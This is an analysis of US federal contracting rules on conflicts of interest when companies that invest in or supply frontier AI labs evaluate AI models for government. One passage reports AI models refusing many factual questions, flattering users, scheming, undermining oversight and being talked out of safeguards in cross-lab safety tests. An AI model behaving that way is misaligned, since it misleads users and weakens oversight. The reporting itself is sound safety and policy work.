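# Conflicts of interest when companies that fund and supply frontier AI labs evaluate AI models for government

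## What is an organizational conflict of interest, and how could one arise in testing an AI model for government?

In US government contracting, a company has an organizational conflict of interest when its other business could bias its work for the government or gives it an unfair advantage in competing for a government contract. *FAR Overhaul*, the current rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR, the rulebook for most federal purchasing), gives the example of a submarine's powerplant. If the Navy pays a firm to direct the powerplant's engineering, that firm should not also sell the Navy the turbines, since it could steer the design towards its own products.

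The same problem can arise when a government wants to know whether an AI model is safe to use. Testing the strongest models takes specialist staff and a lot of computing. Many of the companies with plenty of both also build such models, own shares in the companies that build them, or sell those companies computing. If an agency hires one of them to evaluate another's model, it needs to know who stands to gain or lose money from the result. The contracting rules deal fairly directly with a firm that evaluates its own product, but it is much harder to tell how they apply to a firm that owns part of the company that made the product.

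### Who builds the models and who tests them

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Hyperscalers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run cloud data centres at the largest scale. Chip suppliers, above all Nvidia, sell the processors used in those data centres. These groups overlap a good deal. Google is a hyperscaler that owns a frontier lab. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and also trains its own models, while Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic. The labs are also among the hyperscalers' biggest customers.

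The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, does much of the US government's testing of AI models. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the maker of the Grok models. Under these agreements, CAISI tests models before release and can continue assessing them afterwards. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can find out what a model is able to do without them. Experts from other agencies take part through a task force called TRAINS, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Anthropic and OpenAI had made their own agreements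 in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and CAISI has since renegotiated both.

Microsoft and Google therefore appear in this arrangement as companies whose models are tested. CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, picked the data-labelling company Scale AI as an outside evaluator in 2025, but in its announcement, NIST names no company as a tester of another company's model.

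The government's testing grew over the summer of 2026, but it is hard to tell how much of the new work outsiders will do. In July, NIST unveiled a platform called AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that it would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. In August, the White House settled the details of voluntary tests of how well models can hack, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, according to Rozen (2026) in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The official who confirmed the tests did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished.

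The contracting rules on conflicts of interest apply when an agency pays an outside evaluator, meaning an organisation that tests or assesses a model on the government's behalf. An agreement to hand over a model for testing is not a purchase, so the rules do not apply when federal employees do the testing themselves, though separate ethics laws cover those employees. Subpart 9.5 of the FAR, the part on organizational conflicts, applies to contracts with nonprofit organisations as well as with businesses.

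### The definition and the three types

The FAR defines an organizational conflict of interest in the Code of Federal Regulations' *2.101 Definitions* (2024). A contractor has a conflict if, because of its "other activities or relationships with other persons" ("persons" includes companies), it is unable or potentially unable to give the government impartial help or advice, its objectivity in the contract work is or might be impaired, or it has an unfair competitive advantage. The definition doesn't require proof that the contractor actually gave biased advice. It also sets no ownership threshold, and "relationships" is a broad word.

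Contract lawyers sort these conflicts into three types, which developed through decisions on disputed contract awards. In December 2022, Congress told the regulators to write the types into the FAR. *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (Federal Register, 2025), a rule proposed in January 2025 by the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA, defines each type. The proposal never became law, but it is still the clearest official explanation of them.

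Unequal access to information arises when a firm has information from the government that other bidders lack and that could help it win a contract. For example, a company that tests a lab's unreleased model for an agency could learn where the model is weak and then bid against that lab. Under section 9.505-4 of the existing rules, a contractor that sees other companies' proprietary information while advising the government must sign agreements with those companies to protect the information and use it only for that work.

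A conflict from biased ground rules arises when a contractor has, or may have, materially influenced the requirements or selection criteria for another government contract, and so could skew that competition in its own favor, on purpose or not. In AI testing, this would happen if a company designed the safety benchmark an agency would use to choose a chatbot and then entered its own chatbot.

Impaired objectivity is the type of conflict that matters most for the ties between labs and their backers. It arises when a contractor's financial or other interests give it an incentive to offer advice that is not impartial. For example, an evaluator might own shares in a lab that would rise in value if the lab's model passed. The 2025 definition also covers the interests of a contractor's affiliates, which are roughly the companies under common control with it.

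The types of conflict call for different remedies. A firewall, which separates the people who hold sensitive information from the people who write bids, can address unequal access to information, and the Federal Register proposal treated it as a tool for that purpose. It does little for impaired objectivity. Even if the engineers running the tests never speak to the investment team, their managers know that the company gains or loses by what the engineers find.

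For cases of biased advice, the proposal listed other techniques, such as writing the contract so that the work needs no subjective judgment, or asking more than one contractor. Some of this is possible in AI testing. A contractor that runs a fixed set of questions and reports the score has fairly little room for bias, but it has a great deal when it decides whether the score makes a model "safe enough", which is usually the part an agency most wants help with.

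According to the proposal, existing case law requires the contracting officer (the official who awards and manages the contract) to find that a conflict has been adequately mitigated. The new rule would have loosened this standard by letting the officer accept some risk of impaired objectivity if the risk was manageable and the expected benefit of hiring the firm outweighed it. An agency that badly wanted a hyperscaler's expertise, and judged that it could manage the risk of bias, could then have hired the firm without asking for a waiver.

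Regulators proposed new conflict-of-interest rules in 2011 and withdrew them in 2021. When they rewrote Part 3 of the FAR in the current overhaul, they again left out the new definitions, though they plan to issue a policy later, according to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*.

### The rule on evaluating a competitor

Section 9.505-3 of the FAR specifically addresses evaluators. The codified text, as of 13 March 2026 in *9.505-3 Providing evaluation services*, bars agencies from awarding a contract for "the evaluation of offers for products or services" to a contractor that will evaluate its own offers, or a competitor's, "without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity". The version in *FAR Overhaul* keeps the section number and changes only "shall not" to "must not".

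There are two versions because the overhaul began in 2025 as a set of model deviations, which agencies may adopt in place of the codified regulation. Virtually all agencies have done so, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The formal rulemaking is still under way, so the wording could still change. According to Wiley's later alert, *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, the FAR Council proposed its revision of Part 9, which contains the conflict rules, on 18 September 2026, with comments due by 19 October and no stated date for a final rule.

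Section 9.505-3 covers only the evaluation of offers, which in contracting means bids. It plainly applies if an agency is choosing between several labs' chatbots and pays a hyperscaler to score the bids. But if CAISI paid the same hyperscaler to find out whether a new model can help with cyberattacks, and no agency was buying the model, there would be no offer to evaluate. Much of the testing that people worry about is of this second kind.

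The section permits a company to evaluate its competitor's bid with "proper safeguards" but does not specify them.

The rules can still cover safety testing. The general section, 9.505, covers conflicts in situations that none of the specific rules describe, and directs officers to examine each contract on its own facts. The first of its two underlying principles is to prevent "conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment". Subpart 9.5 also lists technical evaluations among the kinds of work where conflicts are more likely.

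Its closest worked example is about licensing. An agency that regulates an industry hires a contractor to help develop a system for license applications and to process them. The contractor should not act as a consultant to any of the applicants during the work or for a reasonable time afterwards. A lab whose model is being safety tested is in much the same position as an applicant. But the example covers only consulting work, not a contractor that owns part of an applicant or sells it computing.

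### A hyperscaler as the evaluator

Suppose a federal agency hires a hyperscaler to assess whether a lab's model is safe enough for federal use. This is a hypothetical. The announcements described above name no hyperscaler or frontier lab as a paid evaluator of another company's model, though they do not rule out a contract that nobody has publicised. The case comes in three versions:

1. The hyperscaler owns part of the lab whose model it is testing. A favourable report opens the federal market to that lab and makes the stake worth more. The lab may also need more computing to serve its new customers, and may buy it from the hyperscaler.
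2. The hyperscaler owns part of a rival lab. Now an unfavourable report is worth money, and so is a slow one, if the agency buys the rival's model in the meantime.
3. The hyperscaler owns part of both labs. It has something to gain from either verdict, and there is no reason to assume that the two interests cancel out.

If the assessment is part of a purchase, section 9.505-3 fits the three versions rather oddly. The hyperscaler is not testing its own offer in any of them, so the section applies only if the tested lab is a "competitor". For Microsoft and Google it very likely is, because both develop models that CAISI itself tests. But they would be competitors of the lab even if they owned no shares in any lab. The section would then require safeguards because the hyperscaler sells a rival product, when in the first version the bigger worry may be that it goes easy on a lab it partly owns.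 The section would not cover a hyperscaler with a large stake in the tested lab and no competing model of its own, so the officer would have to rely on the general principle instead.

The officer would have to look for possible conflicts as early as possible. Before inviting bids, the officer would also have to send a superior a written analysis of any significant conflict, with a plan to avoid, neutralise or mitigate it. The officer must then award the contract to the winning bidder unless a conflict exists that nobody can avoid or mitigate. Before withholding the contract for that reason, the officer must notify the bidder and give it a chance to respond. If the agency wants the hyperscaler anyway, the agency head or a senior delegate can waive the rules, on a written request that sets out the extent of the conflict.

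All of this depends on the officer knowing about the ties. Under section 9.506, officers look first to the government's own files and to readily available sources such as the trade press and credit rating services. The existing rules have no standard clause requiring bidders to disclose their interests, though the Federal Register proposal would have added one. This gap is serious for AI deals because an officer could learn from the newspapers that a hyperscaler owns part of a lab and still not know about the side agreements on computing and revenue.

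### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rival labs have evaluated each other's models at least once, though not for a government. In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining oversight. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted attempts to talk them out of their safeguards, made up facts, or schemed. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the tests.

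Each company found both strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, mainly over misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some attempts to bypass their safeguards. On questions designed to catch invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and got more wrong.

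This is mildly encouraging for the use of competitors as evaluators, since each firm published results favorable to the other. But the conditions made fairness easier. The models were already on sale, no contract depended on the outcome, and each company knew the other was writing a report about it at the same time. A hyperscaler evaluating a model for an agency would not be evaluated in return, and its report could decide a sale.

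In early August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off its rival OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing it of breaking terms that forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety testing. It was therefore willing to let a competitor test Claude but not use it for product development. A government would have to enforce the same separation if it contracted that competitor to test the model.

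## When do US contracting rules treat two companies as one?

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), two companies are affiliates if one controls or could control the other, or if a third party controls or could control both. The definition, in Part 2, includes indirect control, so a company is also an affiliate of its subsidiary's subsidiary. Because the power to control is enough, an investor that could outvote all the other shareholders is an affiliate even if it has never cast a vote.

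This definition matters because when two companies are affiliated, one's interests are attributed to the other, as if they were its own. The definition gives no ownership percentage and does not explain what control is. The government uses different definitions when it bars contractors from federal work and when it decides whether a firm is a small business, but contracting officers have only the general one for conflicts of interest.

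### What bidders disclose about their owners

A standard provision, *52.204-17*, covers what bidders disclose about ownership. It defines an "immediate owner" as another entity that directly controls the bidder. Signs of control include ownership, interlocking management, shared facilities and shared employees. The "highest-level owner" owns or controls the immediate owner, and no other entity controls it.

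The Civilian Agency Acquisition Council and Defense Acquisition Regulations Council, which wrote the provision, wanted to track performance problems across related corporations and trace supply chains. They did not list preventing biased advice as a purpose. Years later, contractors still have trouble with the two terms, according to SmallGovCon's *SAM Registration*, a guide to the government's contractor database.

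Suppose a lab bids for federal work and has one investor with a 27% stake and another with 14%. The lab has to name the 27% investor only if that investor directly controls it, and the provision sets no ownership threshold for control. Because ownership is one of the listed signs of control, a cautious lab might name the investor anyway. A lab could reasonably leave the investor out if the investor had no board seats or special voting rights. The lab would probably not name the 14% investor unless that investor had some other means of controlling it.

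The gap is bigger if the investor is the bidder, because the provision requires bidders to identify their owners, but not the companies they own or invest in. A hyperscaler that bids to evaluate a lab's model would name its own controlling owner, if it had one, but would not have to disclose its 27% stake in the lab, or even that it owned the lab outright if it did.

In June 2026, the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, proposed deleting the provision and moving its content into broader registration provisions, according to *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* by the law firm Schwabe. Schwabe describes the change as consolidating paperwork and mentions no new question about a bidder's investments.

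### The small-business test for control

The Small Business Administration (SBA) has a much fuller test, because it has to decide which firms are small enough for contracts reserved for small businesses. It adds the revenue or employees of a firm's affiliates to the firm's own, which stops a large company from winning those contracts through a subsidiary.

The test is for determining business size, and contracting officers don't have to follow it when they look into conflicts of interest. It is still useful here because it starts with almost the same wording as the FAR definition and then explains how that wording applies to minority stakes, vetoes and supply contracts. The version current in August 2026, in eCFR's *How does SBA determine affiliation?*, works roughly as follows.

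The SBA first looks at voting shares. An owner controls a company if it holds 50% or more of them, or a smaller block that is large compared with the other blocks. If several minority holdings are about equal, and together are large compared with any other holding, the SBA presumes that each of their owners controls the company, though an owner can rebut this with evidence. If the shares are widely spread and no block is large compared with the others, the SBA treats the board and the chief executive as being in control unless there is evidence to the contrary.

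The SBA also treats share options and convertible securities as if their holders had already exercised or converted them. A note that will convert into voting shares next year can therefore make its holder an affiliate now, unless the conversion is speculative or extremely unlikely. The SBA treats an agreement in principle to merge the same way, but not an agreement to continue merger talks.

A minority owner also counts as controlling a company if it has negative control, meaning it can block decisions of the board or the shareholders, for example by staying away so that a meeting lacks a quorum. The rule makes exceptions for vetoes that investors commonly want, including those over a merger, a sale of the company, a bankruptcy filing or the addition of a new shareholder. It also allows other vetoes over extraordinary decisions if their only purpose is to protect the investment.

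The rule therefore distinguishes vetoes that protect an investment from vetoes that give the investor a say in running the business. A veto over a lab's yearly budget would probably count as negative control. A veto over the lab's choice of cloud provider might also count, because it would limit how the lab runs its ordinary business.

Shared management can also create affiliation, but only if the same people control the board or management of both companies. One investor's nominee on a board of seven would not normally be enough.

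The SBA looks at business ties as well as ownership. It may treat firms as one if their economic interests are substantially identical, and it may presume this if one got 70% or more of its receipts from the other over the previous three fiscal years. The dependent firm can rebut the presumption by showing that it is new or that it remains free to sell the same things to others. In one of the rule's examples, a nine-month-old firm has a $900,000 contract with one customer and a $200,000 contract with another. About 82% of its receipts come from the first customer, but the firm can rebut the presumption because it is new. In another example, a five-year-old firm has about 200 contracts, 195 of them with one customer. The SBA would most likely find the firm and that customer affiliated, unless the firm could show that it was free to sell to others.

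The presumption works in only one direction, because the 70% test applies to the revenue of the company that receives the money. SmallGovCon's *Economic Dependence Affiliation* describes a dispute in which more than 70% of Dentrust's revenue came from LifeHealth. LifeHealth argued that this could not make it an affiliate because it was the one paying.

Finally, the SBA can find affiliation from all the circumstances together, even if no single factor is enough. This makes its test rather broad, so if a tie between two companies doesn't count as affiliation under it, a contracting officer would have a hard time arguing that one "can control" the other under the FAR's shorter definition.

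### The Aetna decision

The FAR defines affiliates, but its definition of an organizational conflict of interest does not use the word. The connection between the two comes from decisions of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which rules on protests by losing bidders. GAO explained it most fully in *Protests of OCHAMPUS Contract Award for Managed Health Care* (1995), known as Aetna.

OCHAMPUS, the office that ran the military's civilian health program, used a consulting firm, Lewin-VHI, to help evaluate bids for a contract worth more than $2.5 billion to manage care in California and Hawaii. One bidder, QualMed, planned to subcontract about $183 million of the work to Value Behavioral Health (VBH), a mental health company. Value Health owned all of both Lewin-VHI and VBH, so Lewin-VHI was helping to decide whether its sister company would get the subcontract.

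OCHAMPUS knew about the relationship and approved a plan, written by Value Health's outside lawyer, to deal with it. The plan barred communication between VBH and the Lewin-VHI evaluators, whose pay did not depend on who won. Lewin-VHI also left the initial scoring of some mental health bids to a second consultant. But Lewin-VHI's staff then challenged that consultant's scores, including those for VBH, at meetings in Lewin-VHI's offices, which led to changes in the scores. QualMed won the contract in what agency officials saw as essentially a tie with another bidder, Foundation Health.

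The plan was also misleading. It left out the dollar value of the subcontract and stated that the two companies shared no officers, which OCHAMPUS had not checked. In fact, the companies had the same corporate secretary, and their boards shared three of their four members.

GAO upheld protests from Aetna and Foundation and recommended that the agency end QualMed's contract, even though there was no evidence that the evaluators had favored VBH. GAO acknowledged that subpart 9.5 did not explicitly address affiliates, but it saw "no basis to distinguish between a firm and its affiliates", at least where the concern was impaired objectivity or biased ground rules.

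GAO reasoned that the conflict belongs to the organisation, including its affiliates, and not to individual employees, so a wall between the two companies was "virtually irrelevant". Value Health argued that Lewin-VHI had a tradition of autonomy and only a tenuous connection to VBH. GAO rejected this argument on the law, and also on the facts because the companies in the group helped each other find business.

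Attribution did not automatically lead to disqualification. GAO agreed that a blanket ban on firms with potential conflicts would go against the regulation, but it found this conflict impossible to mitigate because the subcontract was large, Lewin-VHI had played a big role in the purchase, and the evaluation depended heavily on judgment. In 1992, OCHAMPUS had let Lewin-VHI continue when another sister company stood to supply less than $3 million of software and services over about five years, and GAO called that company's role "de minimis".

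GAO has kept to this approach where one company owns another. Ward & Berry's *Protests Based on Impaired Objectivity Organizational Conflict of Interests* describes a more recent case in which the Air Force ignored how a contractor's duties might benefit a wholly owned subsidiary, and GAO found the Air Force's investigation unreasonable.

Aetna is strong authority on sister companies but much less help with minority shareholders. Value Health owned 100% of both firms, so GAO did not have to decide how large a stake makes companies affiliates.

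### The unfinished rewrite

The attempt to rewrite the conflict rules stems from the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act of December 2022. *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs Big Changes May Be Coming* (Inside Government Contracts, 2025) explains that the Act set no new standards itself. The Act left the FAR Council to write them and to give examples of relationships that could cause conflicts.

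In January 2025, regulators proposed a rule that would have written the Aetna principle into the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR Case 2023-006, *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition*, Federal Register, 2025). Under the proposed definition, a contractor or its affiliate could have a conflict because of a relationship with another entity or with that entity's affiliates.

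The proposal also covered financial interests short of control. Yet none of its nine examples of impaired objectivity involves a contractor that owns a minority stake in the company it evaluates. Several involve consultants who work both for an agency and for companies the agency regulates. The example closest to an investment tie involves researchers with financial ties to a foreign entity.

One of the proposed clauses would have required contractors to promptly report any conflict that arose after they won the contract. This would have been useful for AI evaluations, because a hyperscaler could invest in a lab while testing its model.

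The proposal then stalled. The government's regulatory agenda still listed it as pending that September (Federal Register, 2025), while agencies were adopting the overhauled FAR, which left it out. The Department of Commerce told its contracting officers to use the overhauled text from 15 January 2026 (*PM 2026-06 FAR RFO Deviation*, 2025). CAISI is part of the department, so these instructions would apply if it hired an outside evaluator under a FAR contract. The Defense Department switched to the overhauled Part 9, which contains the conflict rules, on 17 February, under its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9*.

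The overhauled definition of affiliates, as it appears in the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 2 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026), uses the same words as the codified one. In late 2026, an officer who wants to know whose interests count therefore still has to rely on a definition of conflict that refers to "relationships with other persons", a definition of affiliates that depends on control, and the GAO decisions that connect them. The definition of conflict doesn't mention investors or shareholdings, so they can count only if its general words are broad enough to include them.

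The formal rulemaking could still change this. The FAR Council had begun eight of its 12 planned rulemakings by late September, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. One proposal that Schwabe describes would make any section of the FAR that no statute requires expire after four years unless the Council renewed it. The 2022 Act might protect some conflict rules, since it orders the Council to have them, but it is less clear that it would protect the general definition of affiliates.

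### A subsidiary, a 27% shareholder and a supplier

The rules are easiest to apply to a parent and its subsidiaries. If a company's cloud subsidiary bid to evaluate a model built by its AI subsidiary, the two would be affiliates under any version of the test. Under Aetna, the evaluator would be treated as sharing the AI subsidiary's interest. Judging whether a model is safe enough is at least as subjective as the cost estimates in that case, so the company would have a hard time keeping the contract without a waiver.

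A 27% shareholder is much harder to classify, because the answer depends on who owns the other 73%. If the next largest holder has 3%, the SBA would probably find control. If a founder has 60% of the votes, it would not, unless the investor also had a veto that went beyond protecting its money. If another investor has 26% and the rest of the shares are scattered, the SBA would presume that both investors control the lab. If the 27% stake carries no votes and can't convert into shares that do, it adds nothing to the investor's voting power. An officer would need the lab's full list of shareholders and its shareholder agreements to decide, and a private company doesn't normally publish these.

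None of this measures how much the investor stands to gain. If the lab is worth $500 billion and a favorable government report raises its value by 1%, the 27% shareholder's stake gains $1.35 billion. That is over seven times the subcontract in Aetna, before adjusting for inflation, and the gain is the same whether or not the shares carry votes. A wholly owned subsidiary with $10 million at stake would count as an affiliate, while this investor might not. The size of the interest mattered in Aetna, but only after common ownership had established that the interest was Lewin-VHI's.

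A supplier that owns no shares in a lab almost certainly falls outside the definition. Suppose a lab pays a hyperscaler $30 billion a year for computing, out of the hyperscaler's total revenue of $300 billion. That is 10% of the hyperscaler's receipts, far below the SBA's 70% threshold. The lab may be unable to operate without the hyperscaler, but the 70% presumption doesn't cover this dependence because it is based on a company's receipts, not its spending. The SBA could still consider the dependence under its broader language on firms that depend on each other through contracts. A small data-centre company that gets most of its orders from one lab could meet the 70% test, though the government is less likely to choose such a company as an evaluator.

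The January 2025 proposal might have dealt better with suppliers. One of its examples of an unfair competitive advantage was a contractor that helps an agency evaluate technical proposals when one of the contractor's "affiliates or clients" is competing. A lab that buys $30 billion of computing a year from a contractor is that contractor's client in the ordinary sense. The example covers only competitions for government contracts, so it would not have applied directly to a safety test that was not part of a government purchase.

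## Can a tie short of control count as a conflict under the present rules?

A contractor can have a conflict of interest without being anyone's affiliate. The wording of the FAR's definition covers "relationships with other persons", which could include owning 14% of a lab or selling it computing. But GAO and the courts have asked for much more than a relationship, and they leave most of the judgment to the contracting officer.

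### What "relationships" could cover

The first argument for a broad reading is the regulation's wording. The regulation defines "affiliates" in the same part as "organizational conflict of interest", so its drafters could have limited conflicts to affiliates, but they chose a wider word. They also included contractors whose objectivity only "might be" impaired.

GAO has found conflicts that did not depend on common ownership. It upheld a protest by Safal Partners because the winning bidder's subcontractor held a separate contract to monitor grantees and could recommend services that the winning bidder would provide, according to PubKGroup's *Subcontractor That Can Recommend Services That Prime Would Provide Has Unmitigated OCI* (organizational conflict of interest).

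GAO's usual description of impaired objectivity offers one argument for a narrower reading. Inside Government Contracts, in its account of the November 2025 decision in Castro & Company, quotes GAO's standard formula, which concerns a firm whose "actual or potential work under one contract" may prevent it from being objective under another. Owning shares in a lab is not work under a contract. The argument is rather weak, because GAO's summary of its own cases can't narrow the regulation. But the formula does show that GAO is used to seeing mostly contractors who would end up checking their own work.

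A better argument is that "relationships" can't mean every relationship. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes against the government, made this point in 2010. Two firms with offices in the same building have a relationship, but it would be absurd to call that a conflict. The court concluded that there must be "some barometer" of how close is too close. It looked to GAO's past decisions for one and found that GAO wanted to see a direct financial benefit to the firm with the alleged conflict.

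### The Turner dispute

The court case concerned a new hospital at Fort Benning, Georgia. In June 2007, the Army Corps of Engineers hired a joint venture to prepare the hospital's design requirements and help review the bids. One of the two firms in the joint venture, HSMM, belonged to the engineering group AECOM. Turner Construction bid for the building work with a design firm, Ellerbe Becket, as a subcontractor. Turner won the $333 million contract in September 2009. Ellerbe Becket's share was about 1.5% of Turner's bid, or roughly $5 million.

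AECOM had been trying, on and off, to buy Ellerbe Becket. The Federal Circuit's *Turner Construction Co., Inc. v. United States* (2011) sets out the dates. The two companies signed a confidentiality agreement in May 2008. Ellerbe Becket then held an auction, in which AECOM was not the highest bidder, but ended all talks that November without a sale. A month later, the joint venture gave the Army its first draft of the technical requirements, which it finished by April 2009. AECOM reopened talks in May. In July, four HSMM employees sat on the Army's 34-member review board. The companies announced their merger in late October, four weeks after the Army awarded Turner the contract.

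The two losing bidders protested, and GAO ruled on both protests in February 2010. In *McCarthy/Hunt, JV* (2010), GAO held that the interests of AECOM and Ellerbe Becket "effectively were aligned" from August 2008 because of the talks, despite the gaps in them. It found that AECOM had been in a position to skew the competition and had access to useful inside information, and it recommended that the Army drop Turner from the competition. GAO also upheld the companion protest in *B.L. Harbert-Brasfield & Gorrie, JV* (2010).

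GAO rejected one claim in *McCarthy/Hunt*, that the HSMM reviewers' objectivity was impaired. GAO normally presumes that a conflict harmed the losing bidder, but the contracting agency can rebut this. Here the presumption was rebutted because the four reviewers had been relatively critical of Turner. One of them, a mechanical engineer, made three positive comments about Turner's proposal, 11 about one rival's and 15 about the other's. This kind of rebuttal would work badly for an evaluator that owns part of a rival lab, because its bias would lead it to make harsh comments.

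The local Army district asked for a waiver of the conflict. The general with the power to grant one refused, and the Army ended Turner's contract in March 2010. Turner sued, and the Court of Federal Claims ordered the Army to reinstate the contract. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these cases, affirmed that decision in July 2011.

The courts objected mainly that GAO had substituted its own judgment for the contracting officer's, when it was supposed to ask only whether her decision was reasonable. After the protests, she had produced a 150-page report on who knew about the talks and when, with declarations from 42 people, and had concluded that there was no conflict. GAO overruled her on the alignment of interests with little explanation beyond the words "in our view". On access to information, it relied on the possibility that some employees had seen something useful, without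 identifying what. The Court of Federal Claims also noted that GAO had held in another case five months earlier that two firms' plans to work together did not create a conflict.

The courts decided only that GAO could not overrule an officer who had investigated carefully and found no conflict. They did not rule out that merger talks can create one. If the officer had investigated just as carefully and excluded Turner, the courts might well have upheld that decision.

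A 1986 Federal Circuit decision that the U.S. Court of Federal Claims discusses supports this. A Navy employee who had worked extensively on a planned purchase left to join one of the bidders, NKF Engineering, which then submitted a final offer 33% below its first. The Navy disqualified NKF, and the Federal Circuit upheld the decision because the circumstances looked improper, whether or not NKF had received inside information. The case concerned one person's conflict, but courts have since applied its reasoning to conflicts between companies.

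### What "hard facts" means for an investment or a supply contract

People usually read *Turner* as requiring that a finding of conflict rest on "hard facts", not "suspicion and innuendo", phrases that come from an earlier Federal Circuit decision. The facts need only show that a conflict exists or could exist, not that anyone gave biased advice.

PubKGroup describes a protest that failed because the protester could not identify any specific non-public information that anyone had seen or shared.

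Ties between labs and their backers should mostly pass this test. A shareholding, a board seat or a signed computing contract is a hard fact once it can be documented, but a rumour that a hyperscaler plans to invest in a lab is not. Negotiations fall in between, and after *Turner* a losing bidder would struggle to overturn an award by citing negotiations alone.

Another difficulty is that officers only have to deal with "significant" potential conflicts. The Federal Circuit repeated an earlier definition of these as conflicts that give a bidder a substantial and unfair advantage through information that others may not have. This definition fits poorly with an evaluator that owns shares in the lab whose model it is evaluating but may have no secret information. A hyperscaler could cite the definition in its defence, but the argument would probably fail because GAO has continued to treat impaired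 objectivity as a separate type of conflict since *Turner*.

### Alliances, royalties, debts and customers

Several GAO decisions deal with commercial ties between companies that did not own each other. In *American Management Systems, Inc* (2000), the Department of Veterans Affairs had hired KPMG to advise it on which new financial software to choose and to help install it. American Management Systems, one of four competing vendors, complained that KPMG had business relationships with the other three, including Oracle, which won.

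KPMG and Oracle had a marketing alliance for government work, with a formula for splitting the revenue when they bid together. The department was buying the software and the installation separately, so the formula did not apply to either purchase. A protester argued that KPMG would still gain in the long run, because the alliance would bring in more work as more agencies used Oracle. GAO called this speculative and too remote, and denied the protest.

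GAO's decision also summarises two earlier cases with the same result. In the 1998 case, a consultant who helped an agency evaluate bids was entitled to trademark royalties from the winner, but on products other than the ones the agency was buying. In the 1996 case, a contractor's affiliate was owed money by an organisation that the contractor might advise, but GAO thought the link between the contract and the repayment was indirect.

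In its 2009 decision on a protest by L-3 Services, GAO considered past and hoped-for work. A firm called FCI supplied advisers who helped the Air Force evaluate a bid in which SI International was a subcontractor. SI had recently worked as FCI's own subcontractor, and the two had considered doing more work together. GAO said that their plans had no bearing on the matter, and that any benefit to FCI from favoring the bid was too remote. It contrasted this with cases in which a firm makes judgments that "directly influence its own well-being". (GAO upheld other complaints about the same award.)

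GAO's *Solers Inc., a Peraton Company* (2020) most closely addresses dependence on a customer. VISTA, a small company, supplied two advisers to a Defense Department agency for a contract that Booz Allen won at about $36.7 million. Solers, which had bid about $33 million, argued that VISTA depended financially on Booz Allen and so wanted Booz Allen to win. VISTA was Booz Allen's subcontractor on two contracts, Booz Allen was VISTA's on a third, and the two were pursuing more work together.

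GAO denied the protest, partly because VISTA's employees had only reviewed documents and done administrative work, and had not evaluated the bids. GAO never worked out how much of VISTA's income came from Booz Allen, so the decision doesn't establish that dependence on a customer is harmless. It does suggest that a protester should bring figures showing that dependence.

GAO reached the opposite result in *Greenleaf Construction Company, Inc* (2006). The Department of Housing and Urban Development hired the Chapman Law Firm to manage and sell foreclosed homes in Ohio and Michigan, and to oversee the company that handled the closings in Ohio. Chapman's owner had also owned that company. The contract prohibited this, and he sold the closing company, but he was still receiving weekly payments, as Government Executive's *Debate over contractor conflicts of interest heats up* (2006) reported.

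GAO upheld the protest because HUD had not reasonably considered the payments. The sale had ended the owner's interest in the closing company's profits, but Crowell & Moring's *OCI Mitigation Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2006) explains that he still depended on the company's ability to pay him, which could affect how strictly his firm supervised it. A second protest failed the following year. By then, according to GAO's *Greenleaf Construction Company, Inc* (2007), notarized documents showed that all his financial ties to the company had ended.

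These cases seem to differ in how much else had to happen before the contractor's work for the government could make it money. KPMG would have gained only if Oracle's success led to later contracts that the two won together, and FCI only if SI favored it in return. Chapman's owner was already receiving payments supported by the business of the company Chapman would supervise.

### Applying these decisions to AI labs

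*Greenleaf* is the best support for counting a compute commitment as a conflict. A lab that has promised to buy computing for years owes the supplier years of payments, and the supplier needs the lab to remain able to pay. A supplier that then evaluates the lab's model for an agency is in much the same position as Chapman's owner.

The supplier could reply that Chapman would have overseen the closing company's work continuously, while a single federal evaluation may hardly affect the finances of a lab with billions of dollars in revenue. This argument is fairly convincing for a routine chatbot purchase, but much less so for a safety test that could delay the lab's most important model or a report that other customers would rely on.

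Another common tie is that hyperscalers resell access to labs' models through their own clouds. If the agency would buy the tested model through the evaluator's cloud, and the evaluator keeps part of the price, the evaluator benefits directly. KPMG's formula, by contrast, did not apply to the purchase KPMG advised on. If the agency would buy from the lab instead, the evaluator could cite the KPMG decision and argue that any later gain from the model's popularity is speculative.

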